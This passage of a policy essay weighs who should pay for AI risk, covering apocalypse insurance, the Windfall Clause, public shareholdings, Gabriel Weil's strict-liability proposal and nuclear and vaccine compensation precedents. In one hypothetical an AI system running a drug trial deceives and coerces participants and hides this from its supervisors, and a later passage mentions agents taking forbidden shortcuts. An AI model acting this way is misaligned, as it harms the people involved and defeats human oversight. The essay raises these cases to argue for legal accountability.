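Bostrom answered that he does not endorse a view that counts only existing people, but thinks it should be considered alongside others. He also thinks it is closer to how voters and governments behave than a view that gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true of how governments spend money, but it does not follow that the same voters are indifferent to human extinction.

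Even the majority that Häggström asks for would not settle who owes what. If 60% of the world's 8.2 billion people voted for a launch, about 3.3 billion would not have agreed to it, and many of those who did would be parents deciding for their children. A majority can approve a project without cancelling the claims of people it harms. If the residents of a valley vote for a road, the state must still pay the farmer whose land it takes. Accepting the benefit later is not consent to the risk either. By the time someone takes a rejuvenation treatment, the risk is over, and she never had a chance to refuse it.

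### Apocalypse insurance

If people have not consented to a risk, a developer might still pay them for exposing them to it, as the Risk Compensation Principle suggests. Nate Soares has sketched such a payment, which he calls apocalypse insurance. He co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Bostrom's paper argues against.

Ordinary liability insurance pays the victims after an accident. Insurance against the end of the world would be useless to them, and also very cheap, because no insurer would ever have to pay a claim. Soares therefore thinks that the money should go to everyone at risk in advance, as compensation for endangering them. He argues that this follows even from a strict belief in free markets. If a company takes risks with other people's lives that it could not afford to pay for, it keeps the gains and leaves them with the losses, which he regards as a form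 of theft. He would prefer that AI companies had to pay for this insurance or shut down. But he doubts that this is achievable, so as a last resort he calls on governments to halt the development of advanced AI.

One commentator on the proposal tried to work out the price from a forecast of a 0.38% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2100. The calculation valued the world at 20 times its yearly output and spread the cost over 77 equal annual payments. The result was about $100 billion a year, or $12 for each person alive. That is nearly all the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their third-quarter rate. The commentator considered this a vast underestimate because it puts no value on human lives. People who think the risk is 10% would get a figure 26 times as large.

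The commentator also noticed that a developer could avoid paying for apocalypse insurance by promising humanity a larger share of future wealth. Suppose it plans to keep 10% of all the wealth that superintelligence creates and leave humanity the rest. When billed for the insurance, it offers to keep only 9%. The company would have paid nothing, and everyone would be in as much danger as before, though the trade might look fair because 1% of that wealth could be worth far more than $100 billion.

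The 10% is also a problem, because a developer can pay people with a share of the future only if it has a better claim to that share than they do. A guest who planned to eat all of the cake in your kitchen, and then decides to eat only half, has not given you the other half.

Still, banning developers from paying for risks with promises could block a project worth pursuing. If a project had a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of making it wonderful, most of the money to pay for the risk would exist only after it succeeded. Soares would let companies borrow against their future success.

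Few banks would lend a developer much against wealth that might never arrive. But if one did, the developer could pay the people at risk now, and the bank would bear the risk that the loan was never repaid. If no lender will take that risk, it is hard to see why the girl in Azerbaijan should accept a developer's promise as payment.

A promise can still have value even if it fails when everyone dies, since cash would be no use to the dead either. The larger doubt is whether people would receive what they were promised if all goes well. Suppose a company promises to pay someone $1,000 after a success. If she has a 90% chance of surviving, the company has a 50% chance of making the profits, and there is a 20% chance that the money then reaches her, the promise is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $1,000, or $90, before discounting for the wait. A developer can raise the 20% chance by making the promise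 binding.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract for this purpose. Before any of them had a serious prospect of enormous profits, AI companies would commit to donating part of such profits for the good of humanity. The paper's main reasons were unemployment and inequality. But a shorter paper of the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), gave a reason closer to the benefit-burden principle. It argued that it would be wrong for a few people to take the windfall, partly because humanity at large "will have borne the risk".

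The amount due depends on a company's yearly profit as a share of the world's economic output. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

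Shared among 8.2 billion people, that is about $60 per person per year. At the price used earlier for the villager in Azerbaijan, $100 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, these payments would cover a risk of that size in under two years. At the same rate, a 1 in 100 risk would cost $10,000 per person, which would take nearly 170 years to pay.

The clause would raise very little from profits on the scale that investors now expect. A company owes nothing until its annual profit passes about $120 billion, which is 0.1% of the world's yearly output of roughly $120 trillion. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, combined profits of around $240 billion a year would justify the share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies would then owe at most a few hundred million dollars a year, less than ten cents per person worldwide.

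Companies might sign such a contract because it would probably cost them little. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company had a 1% chance of making the $5 trillion, and put the cost of its promise at about $650 million in today's terms. They argued that American law would allow directors to make the promise because it would cost so little, much as it allows them to grant share options that may turn out to be worth billions. But the promise would then also be worth only about $650 million to the people who receive it, or eight cents each. The clause could be very valuable to them if the windfall came, but it is worth almost nothing as payment today for a risk of death.

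Enforcement is another weakness. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise. Large payments would fall due only once the company was earning more than 1% of everything the world produced, and few governments would find it easy to make such a company pay. The girl would struggle to sue, because the contract is between the company and whoever distributes the money. She would depend on the distributor to bring the case and then to include her among the recipients.

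### From a clause to a shareholding

Legal work on the idea has not advanced much. A project to make the clause enforceable in several countries, *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, stopped in 2023 because its author had other research to do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI, describes a successor called the Windfall Trust, which would explore a fund belonging to all of humanity, with a share for everyone born. That would suit the girl better than a donation because she would have her own claim. For now the trust mostly develops policy ideas. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* reports that few policymakers are preparing specific responses to the economic effects of AI.

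In 2026 American politicians took up a different version, in which the public would own part of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national fund, which Schena (2026) discusses in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* as a possible answer to job losses. According to the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would hand over 50% of their shares as a one-off tax within 90 days of the law's passing. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $1.5 trillion at recent prices, or roughly $4,400 per American.

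President Trump also liked the idea of public ownership. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). But Stan (2026) found that no legal mechanism for public ownership existed (*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In July, Abdullahi (2026) wrote that OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, far less than the 50% Sanders wanted (*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At OpenAI's November valuation, 5% would come to about $180 per American.

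Shares that the public already holds are better payment than a promise to donate profits later. They have a price today, and their owner does not have to rely on the company's goodwill, whereas people must rely on goodwill to receive the gifts that Anthropic's founders have pledged. But owning shares also gives the owner a reason to want the company to grow quickly. A government that held half of OpenAI would be deciding whether the company had to wait nine years for a safer launch, and would lose money if it made the company wait.

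According to the text of Sanders's bill on the U.S. Senate website, AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and its wealth "must benefit humanity". The bill would place the fund in the US Treasury and give the girl in Azerbaijan no shares, though a failed launch would kill her as surely as it would kill any American.

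## Strict liability for AI developers: would it discourage useful AI?

The Windfall Clause and Sanders's fund would give the public a share of the wealth AI creates. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants lawsuits to make developers pay for AI's dangers, including catastrophes that have not happened. If his plan worked as intended, developers would count harm to strangers among their own costs.

The public-benefit objection to strict liability is economic. A developer keeps only a small part of the value its products create, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may abandon projects that do far more good than harm. This could happen even if every victim had a fair claim to payment.

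### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. People who do either must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. Weil would treat training and deploying advanced AI models the same way.

Strict liability alone does not deal with the largest risks, because no company could pay for a million deaths. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, that would cover about 1,000 deaths. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's own loss, in lawsuits over small accidents that could easily have been much worse.

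Weil (2024) illustrates this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* with an imagined AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

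This would compensate people for exposure to risk very unevenly. Everyone in the world bore the risk of the catastrophe, but the 100 participants would collect the entire $2 billion. An equal split would give each person in the world about 24 cents. Weil aims to deter developers, though, and deterrence depends on how much they pay and hardly at all on who receives the money.

The deterrent also depends on how often a dangerous system causes a small accident first. If only one in ten deployments of such a system led to a lawsuit like this one, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and courts would have to multiply the award by ten to make up the difference. Weil accepts that his plan works poorly if developers expect few of these small accidents.

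American courts could not easily make such an award today. They generally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and they are reluctant to let these greatly exceed the victim's loss, whereas in the example they are 200 times as large. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules, but legislation would be quicker and clearer. He would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Under his plan, a company that could neither buy insurance nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself could not deploy. He was still presenting the same plan in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

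### Paying for all the harm and keeping a tenth of the benefit

Economists say that a firm *internalises* an externality when it bears the cost or receives the benefit that would otherwise fall on outsiders. In a footnote to their Risk Compensation Principle, Bostrom and colleagues stated the economic objection that internalising the bad effects of an activity but not the good ones "could produce worse incentives than if neither kind of externality were internalized".

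Suppose an AI product is worth 100 to its users, who pay 10 for it. It costs nothing to run and causes expected harm of 20 to other people. The table shows who gains and loses under different rules.

| Situation | Developer | Users | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 10 | 90 | −20 | 80 |
| Full liability, same price | −10 | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| Developer withdraws the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
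| Full liability, price rises by 20 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 80 |

Full liability turns the developer's profit of 10 into a loss of 10. If the price can't rise, the developer will withdraw the product, and society will lose 80 to spare outsiders a loss of 20. The developer is in the same position as the owner of the cheap-brick kiln in the discussion of Bramwell's test.

A formula by Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat, which Hylton (2006) discusses in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, measures how far such a developer's incentives are from the ideal. It says that an actor's incentives are right when

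m − qd = b − ph

where *m* is the actor's reward, *qd* the damages it can expect to pay, *b* the benefit to others and *ph* the expected harm. In the example, *m* is 10, *b* is 100 and *ph* is 20, so *qd* would have to be 10 − 100 + 20, or −70. The developer should receive 70 rather than pay 20. That is the objection at its most extreme, and it applies to decisions about how much to invest. For the simpler decision whether to release the product at all, it is enough that the developer makes some profit.

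Excusing developers from paying for harm is a crude way to encourage useful AI, because the exemption is worth more to developers whose products do more harm. It saves nothing for the developer of a harmless product worth 100 to its users. Suppose another product is worth 15 to its users, sells for 10 and does 20 of harm. The exemption saves its developer 20, so the developer goes ahead and makes 10, while society loses 5.

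### Blasting, water pipes and zoos

The law professor Keith Hylton believes that judges have long weighed benefits to outsiders, even when they did not use the language of economics. In Hylton (2024), *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect*, he argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on how an activity's costs to outsiders compare with its benefits to them. When the two are roughly equal, or when people impose similar risks on each other, the law requires only reasonable care, as it does for driving. When the costs to outsiders are much larger than the benefits, as with blasting, the law imposes strict liability so that people will do less of the activity.

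The exceptions to strict liability are the best evidence for this theory. *Rylands v. Fletcher* held the owner of a reservoir liable without fault, but in *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913) the judges refused to extend that rule to an ordinary water supply. Hylton attributes the refusal to the water supply's benefits to society. A person who keeps a dangerous animal is usually strictly liable, yet some courts have required only reasonable care of zoos, wildlife parks and the owners of dogs that control predators. A tiger is as hard to control in a zoo as in a back garden, so the difficulty of control cannot explain the zoo's exception, but its benefit to the neighbourhood might.

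Hylton quotes Commissioner Earl's passage on the general good in *Losee* as an example of a court noticing the benefits of new technology. On this reading, Earl's argument is stronger than it seemed as a claim about fairness. He can argue that boilers do outsiders so much good that courts should not discourage their use, without claiming that Losee had been compensated for his ruined buildings.

AI's place in this scheme depends on which benefits count as external. Hylton sees no reason to think that medicine has unusually large external benefits, because most patients know that they are getting more than they pay for. The market already takes that kind of benefit into account. If the same is true of AI, the 90 that users gain in the example is not an external benefit. The product then has external costs of 20 and no external benefits, so Hylton's theory would recommend strict liability.

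Defenders of developers would have to point to benefits for people outside the deal. Some of these benefits are very large, such as the free software repairs from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but a model that writes advertisements does much less for outsiders. Hylton's approach would therefore favour some uses of AI over others, as the law favours zoos over private owners of tigers, without exempting the whole industry.

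*The Domain of Torts* argues that the form of liability depends on whether the person who caused the harm was seeking a private or a public benefit. A company that sells AI subscriptions is seeking a private benefit, even if its products also benefit the public. A public laboratory that publishes a model for medical research would have a better claim to lenient treatment.

### When the price can rise, and when it can't

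The simplest answer to the objection is in the last row of the table. If the developer raises its price from 10 to 30, it pays for the harm and still makes 10, and users still gain 70, so the useful product stays available. Users can afford the higher price because of the benefit they receive, which had seemed to be a reason to excuse the developer.

Passing liability costs on to users fails most obviously for free products. Collis found that many users would give up AI tools for a month in return for $1, so they presumably wouldn't pay more than that to keep them. A developer that charged every free user even a small fee might lose many of them, though those who left would be the people who valued the product least. It could instead recover the money from advertisers or business customers, or limit the features that cause most of the harm.

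Open-weight models are a harder problem because a developer cannot charge people for using a model they have downloaded, but might still have to pay for the harm they do with it. Weil says that Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. Developers that cannot pass this cost on to users may stop releasing open models, and people in poor countries would then lose some of the AI they can most easily afford. However, developers also have no control over downloaded models, which is a reason to expect more harm from them.

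Competition makes it easier to pass on the cost if every seller has to pay it. If one seller escapes liability because it is abroad or has no money to pay damages, it can undercut the others, and some of the harm will continue but come from a different company. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that it may not be practical.

The share of the cost that customers pay therefore varies. Courts have not yet held AI developers liable often enough to provide much evidence, but a simple model shows what to expect. Suppose 100 people value a chatbot at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100 a month. The chatbot costs nothing to run, and each subscriber's use does $4 of harm to outsiders.

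| Market | Price without liability | Price with liability | Subscribers without liability | Subscribers with liability | Society's monthly gain without liability | Society's monthly gain with liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | $50 | $52 | 50 | 48 | $3,550 | $3,456 |
| Many competing sellers | $0 | $4 | 100 | 96 | $4,600 | $4,608 |

A single seller passes on half of the $4 and absorbs the rest. Its high price had already excluded people who would have benefited, and two more now leave, so society loses $94, or under 3% of the total gain. With many sellers, customers pay the whole $4 and four people leave. They valued the service at only $2 each on average, less than the harm their use caused, so society gains $8. The real market for AI probably lies between these cases.

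The effect is small in both cases because the harm is small compared with the benefit. If the harm were $60 per subscriber, liability would drive most customers out of either market. But many of those customers would otherwise be using a product that did more harm to other people than good to them.

### Rewarding the benefits separately

Where prices cannot rise, a government could make developers pay for harm and reward them separately for benefits. In the first example, a grant of 15 would turn the developer's loss of 10 into a profit of 5. Taxpayers would pay 15, outsiders would receive full compensation, and society would keep its gain of 80. Weil similarly proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI that benefit outsiders. He notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies.

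He concludes that letting developers pass their risks to other people makes sense only if liability would destroy external benefits greater than the harm it prevents, and if there is no better way to reward those benefits. The second condition is easier to satisfy than he suggests, because governments may give the rewards to companies with good lobbyists, and nobody knows in advance which model will lead to a new medicine. But an exemption from liability requires at least as much knowledge, and it gives the most help to the companies whose products do the most harm.

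A grant also makes it clearer who pays. Taxpayers share the cost of a product that benefits the public, and they can see how much it is. An exemption leaves the cost with the people the product injures.

### Keating on spreading the cost

If developers are liable, customers who did nothing wrong may end up paying, but Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, treats this as a large part of the case for liability. He argues that a firm can be right to take a risk and still wrong to refuse to pay for the accidents that result. The fairest arrangement, in his view, spreads the cost of those accidents across the people who benefit from the activity, including the firm's customers.

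Keating contrasts two kinds of accident. In an 1850 Massachusetts case, a man raised a stick to separate two fighting dogs and hit someone behind him. Making him pay when he wasn't at fault would have moved the loss from one unlucky person to another. A company that bottles enough Coke, however, can predict roughly how many bottles will burst and include the cost in the price of every bottle, so nobody bears much of it.

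A developer with hundreds of millions of users is more like the bottling company. Some of its agents will damage some booking systems, and with enough experience it could estimate the yearly cost. If 100 million users each paid 50 cents a year, the developer could pay 1,000 clinics $50,000 each. The broad benefit of AI then supports the clinics' claim, because the many people who benefit can easily share the cost.

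Developers may reply that they aren't responsible when an agent breaks its instructions. Keating's main example is *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunken sailor returned to his Coast Guard ship at night and, for no clear reason, turned wheels that controlled the drydock holding the ship. The dock flooded, and the government had to pay its owner. The judge doubted that making the government pay would prevent future accidents, since locks on the wheels would have worked better than screening sailors. He thought the government should pay because trouble of this kind was characteristic of running a ship with a crew. If the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would not have been liable. This reasoning applies well to an agent that takes forbidden shortcuts to finish a task, because such shortcuts are a characteristic risk of AI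 agents.

The argument for spreading costs is weaker for catastrophes, because it depends on accidents being frequent enough to predict, and no developer can learn from experience what a trillion-dollar disaster would cost. Keating's reasoning therefore supports liability for ordinary losses. The case for Weil's punitive damages depends almost entirely on deterrence.

A flat price increase would also take a larger share of poorer users' income. An extra $2 a month is $24 a year, which is 0.12% of a $20,000 income but 0.012% of a $200,000 income. Poorer users might also get less back, because damages usually replace lost wages. If an accident keeps two people out of work for a year, one who earned $30,000 recovers a fifth as much in lost wages as one who earned $150,000, although both paid the same extra $24.

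Developers could reduce this unfairness by charging according to risk, so that a business whose agent sends thousands of emails would pay far more than a person who asks for recipes. Insurers would notice the difference, and so would developers that had to pay the claims. Without liability, though, poor people injured by AI bear the cost themselves in one large sum, and many have no savings to cover it.

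### How liability can lead to more useful activity

The examples so far assume that the harm is fixed, but a developer can often reduce it. Suppose the developer in the first table could spend 3 on safety and cut the expected harm from 20 to 5. Even if it could not raise its price, it would then make 10 − 3 − 5 = 2, so it would keep the product on the market. Society would gain 92 instead of 80. Without liability, the developer would have no financial reason to spend the 3.

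Negligence law might also make it spend the 3, if a court knew that this precaution existed. Under a formula that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of the injury it would prevent, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

Here 3 is less than 15, so the developer would be careless not to take the precaution. If it did take the precaution, it would owe nothing for the remaining 5. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, argues that this encourages too much risky activity. A court asks whether a driver was texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. In AI cases, he expects courts to ask whether a developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built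 that kind of system at all.

A negligence rule can also discourage useful activity. Weil borrows an example about a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. At low output the factory earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm, and at high output it earns $1,100 and does $130 of harm. A taller chimney costs $120 and prevents all the harm. Under negligence, the factory needs the chimney only at high output, where the chimney costs less than the harm it prevents. High output with the chimney would leave the factory $980, so it chooses low output, keeps $1,000 and leaves its neighbours with $110 of harm. Under strict liability, low output would leave it $890 and high output with the chimney $980, so it produces more and harms nobody. Strict liability will not always have such good results, but the example shows that it does not have to reduce output.

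### What critics say about uncertainty and lawsuits

Courts calculate harm less precisely than in these examples. Critics of liability point out that several important American industries grew up protected from liability. Websites are not generally liable for what their users post, and software companies have long disclaimed responsibility in contracts that their customers have to accept. If juries awarded damages far above the harm AI caused, developers might well hold back useful products. This is a good argument against careless awards, especially punitive damages that depend on a jury's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If a jury put the risk in Weil's clinical trial at 2% instead of 0.2%, the punitive award would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion, or from about 4% of OpenAI's yearly revenue to about 40%.

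Weil answers that any safety policy requires somebody to estimate such risks, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He adds that juries need only be roughly right on average, because developers respond to the payments they expect. That may hold for a large company with many cases, but a small developer could go bankrupt after one estimate that is too high, before errors in other cases could offset it.

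Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, argued in 2025 for a federal moratorium on state AI rules. He thought a patchwork of state liability laws would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers in particular, and that judges and state governments lacked the necessary technical knowledge. Weil replied that limited expertise in government is a reason to prefer liability, because liability gives companies a motive to apply their own expertise. Weil had also argued in 2024 that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, since they do not have to decide how careful a developer should have been. It also does not require companies to follow fifty different sets of safety procedures. This answers the objection about a patchwork better than the one about small developers. Required insurance could be expensive for a newcomer with no safety record and might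 protect the largest developers from competition, although people injured by a small developer's model lose as much as those injured by a large one's.

Other critics accept that negligent developers should pay but think it unfair to charge careful ones, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee what a model will do. They also doubt that advanced AI should be classed with dynamite and tigers, whose dangers everyone recognises. One proposal is to keep a fault standard but make the developer prove that it was careful. That would help victims who cannot find out what the company did, and it is probably easier to pass into law. But if nobody can guarantee that a model is safe, some accidents will happen even when developers are careful. Someone has to bear the cost of those accidents, and the unfairness of charging a careful developer has to be weighed against the unfairness of leaving the cost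 with a careful stranger who made no money from the model.

Some critics would rely on contracts, in which a developer and its customers agree in advance who pays for what. A hospital might get less generous terms than a florist because its mistakes cost more. This could work well between companies, but a stranger who receives a phishing email has no contract with the developer. Lawsuits are also expensive for small victims. If a clinic that lost $50,000 needed $80,000 of expert evidence to prove that a developer had been careless, suing for negligence would not be worthwhile. Under strict liability, the clinic would not have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to show that the developer's model caused the damage.

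### The law in December 2026

American developers are liable for negligence under ordinary state law, but no general rule makes them strictly liable for what their models do. Even under strict liability for defective products, many states require a victim who challenges a product's design to prove that a safer design was available, which is close to proving that the maker was careless. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product.

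The bills before legislatures differ on when developers should be liable. The New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers strictly liable to their own users, whom Weil considers better protected than outsiders. Hawley's plan for AI break-ins would help outsiders, but only if the AI's design was reckless. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would shield developers from liability for some of the largest disasters.

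A 2025 Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, Senate Bill 358, is closer to his proposal. A victim would have to show that the AI system's conduct would be a legal wrong if a human had done it. If neither the user nor a company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct, the original developer would pay. Many legal wrongs depend on intent, so the bill would let a court presume that an AI system had the same intention the court would infer from a human's behaviour, unless the developer could rebut that presumption. The federal moratorium that Frazier supported would have threatened state laws like this, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill in July 2025.

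The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in some respects. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. When the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. Open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt, which partly addresses the problem of free models.

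The directive also gives companies a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. It protects innovation but can leave victims of such defects without compensation under the directive, and many of the worst AI failures may be of this kind. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal to help victims prove fault in AI cases, so that proposal will not fill the gap.

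Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work at all. A clinic could not use it to recover the cost of repairing its booking system, and a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it either. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, so a person who lost $20,000 to a phishing agent would still have to rely on national law, which usually means proving that someone was at fault.

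## Nuclear power and childhood vaccines: who pays when the public benefits

In 1957 Congress limited what nuclear power companies would have to pay after an accident, and in 1986 it limited lawsuits against the makers of childhood vaccines. It protected both industries because it thought the public needed their products. Lawmakers accepted that nearly everyone would benefit, but they still found another source of money for the victims rather than treating that benefit as their compensation.

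### A cap on nuclear accidents

In the 1950s, power companies told Congress that they would not build nuclear plants if they faced unlimited claims. They thought a major accident very unlikely, but the Atomic Energy Commission estimated in 1957 that one at a small reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Price-Anderson Act of that year required plant owners to buy all the liability insurance they could get, then about $60 million, and promised up to $500 million more from the government. The Act capped the combined liability of everyone responsible for an accident at the total, $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in the Commission's estimate.

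Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977) called the reasoning behind the Act "somewhat puzzling", because the companies described the risk as tiny but refused to invest while they had to bear it. If they were right about the risk, insurance should have been cheap. The companies could have answered that insurers cannot price an accident that has never happened, and that a single accident might bankrupt them. AI developers are in much the same position today.

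Congress later changed who would pay. From 1966, companies had to give up their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims would not need to prove carelessness. From 1975, every reactor owner had to contribute after an accident at any reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts for July 2025. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners owe up to about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the pool, plus a surcharge of up to 5%. The table shows how the fund has changed, in millions of dollars.

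| Source of money | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | 60 | 140 | 500 |
| All reactor owners | 0 | 315 | 15,760 |
| Federal government | 500 | 105 | 0 |
| Total | 560 | 560 | 16,260 |

In 1957 the nuclear industry needed taxpayers to back 89% of the fund. Today it covers its own accidents up to the cap without taxpayer money, even though victims can claim far more than they could then. Its customers presumably pay part of the cost through their electricity bills.

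The money would arrive slowly after a very large accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), owners never have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting everything they owe would take nearly seven years. Congress would have to approve any payment above the cap, and the Act does not specify where that money would come from. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has cost its operator more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, or about $67 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. The American fund would cover about 24% of claims that large. Residents cannot insure themselves against the shortfall, because American property insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

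No American accident has come close to the cap. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

### The neighbours of two plants in the Carolinas

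In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and 40 local residents sued to have the cap struck down. The residents lived near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina. Judge James McMillan ruled for them in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977). He held that Congress had sought a benefit for the whole of society but placed its cost on "an arbitrarily chosen segment", the people an accident would injure. He wrote that an airline passenger who accepts limited compensation can at least choose not to fly, but the neighbour of a nuclear plant "has no option at all".

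McMillan suggested two fairer arrangements. Power companies could finance a pool, so that their shareholders and customers would bear the loss, or the Treasury could pay, spreading the loss across everyone who gained indirectly from a larger power supply. He applied the benefit-burden principle to everyone who benefits as well as to those who profit. On that reading, more people should contribute when the benefit is widely shared.

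He also found that the plants probably would not exist without the cap. If so, the cap's defenders had a better argument than Commissioner Earl had against Losee, because the neighbours got electricity that depended on limiting their claims. But Duke's customers a hundred miles away got the same electricity and gave up much less for it. If either of McMillan's alternatives was practical, the neighbours could have had both the electricity and full compensation. Congress had already begun to set up the first alternative, which now makes up most of the fund.

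The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Burger treated it as ordinary economic legislation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. The cap passed that test because it encouraged private investment, experts thought an accident with damages above the cap was extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised to take whatever further action it found necessary. The existence of fairer alternatives did not make the cap unconstitutional, so the decision leaves open whether McMillan was right about fairness.

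Burger also had to answer the complaint that victims received nothing in return for their right to sue. He relied on the compensation fund, though he could have pointed to the electricity, as Earl pointed to the general good. The head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told Congress that "it is collecting a judgment, not filing a lawsuit, that counts". Under the Act, victims were guaranteed $560 million and did not have to prove fault, whereas a power company with unlimited liability might have run out of money after the first few claims.

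### A tax on every dose

Vaccines are a harder test for the victims' claim, because the injured person has usually received the benefit the vaccine was meant to provide. By the mid-1980s Congress feared that lawsuits would lead to vaccine shortages, and in 1986 it created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), an injured person, or a parent, files a claim against the government instead of the manufacturer, and a court officer called a special master decides it. The claimant does not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that its maker was careless.

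The claimant does have to show that the vaccine caused the injury, and can do so in two ways. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which each must begin. If the injury is on the table and began in that period, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the claimant needs medical evidence that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury.

In exchange, the manufacturer gets considerable protection from lawsuits. People with claims above $1,000 must go through the programme before they can sue. They may leave it if they have no decision after 240 days, and they can reject a decision and go to court. But courts generally cannot award damages for a vaccine's unavoidable side effects, so the right to sue is of little use to most claimants.

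A tax of 75 cents a dose pays for the awards (for combined vaccines, it is charged for each disease they prevent). *Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that helps to run the programme, shows that manufacturers distributed about 5.65 billion doses from 2006 to 2024, or nearly 300 million a year. At 75 cents each, those doses would raise about $223 million a year, a little more than the $207 million that the programme paid out in fiscal 2025. Of the claims filed in those nineteen years, 11,050 had led to payment by August 2026, roughly two for every million doses.

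So the people who use vaccines pay for the injuries, a few cents or dollars at a time, and the manufacturer collects the money. Under the same rule, users of an AI product would pay the clinic for its damaged booking system.

Most of the injured belong to the group that benefits. A child who has a severe reaction to a measles vaccine may also be immune to measles, and her vaccination protects other children who cannot have the vaccine. Her parents normally accepted the benefit, even if a school required the vaccine. The benefit and the injury also both affect her health, so the case for set-off is stronger than it was for the turbines' neighbours or for Hugging Face. Yet the programme's awards cover her medical care, lost earnings and suffering without subtracting the value of her immunity. Congress accepted almost all of the public-benefit objection's claims about vaccines and still provided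 full compensation for many of her losses.

### Complaints about the programme

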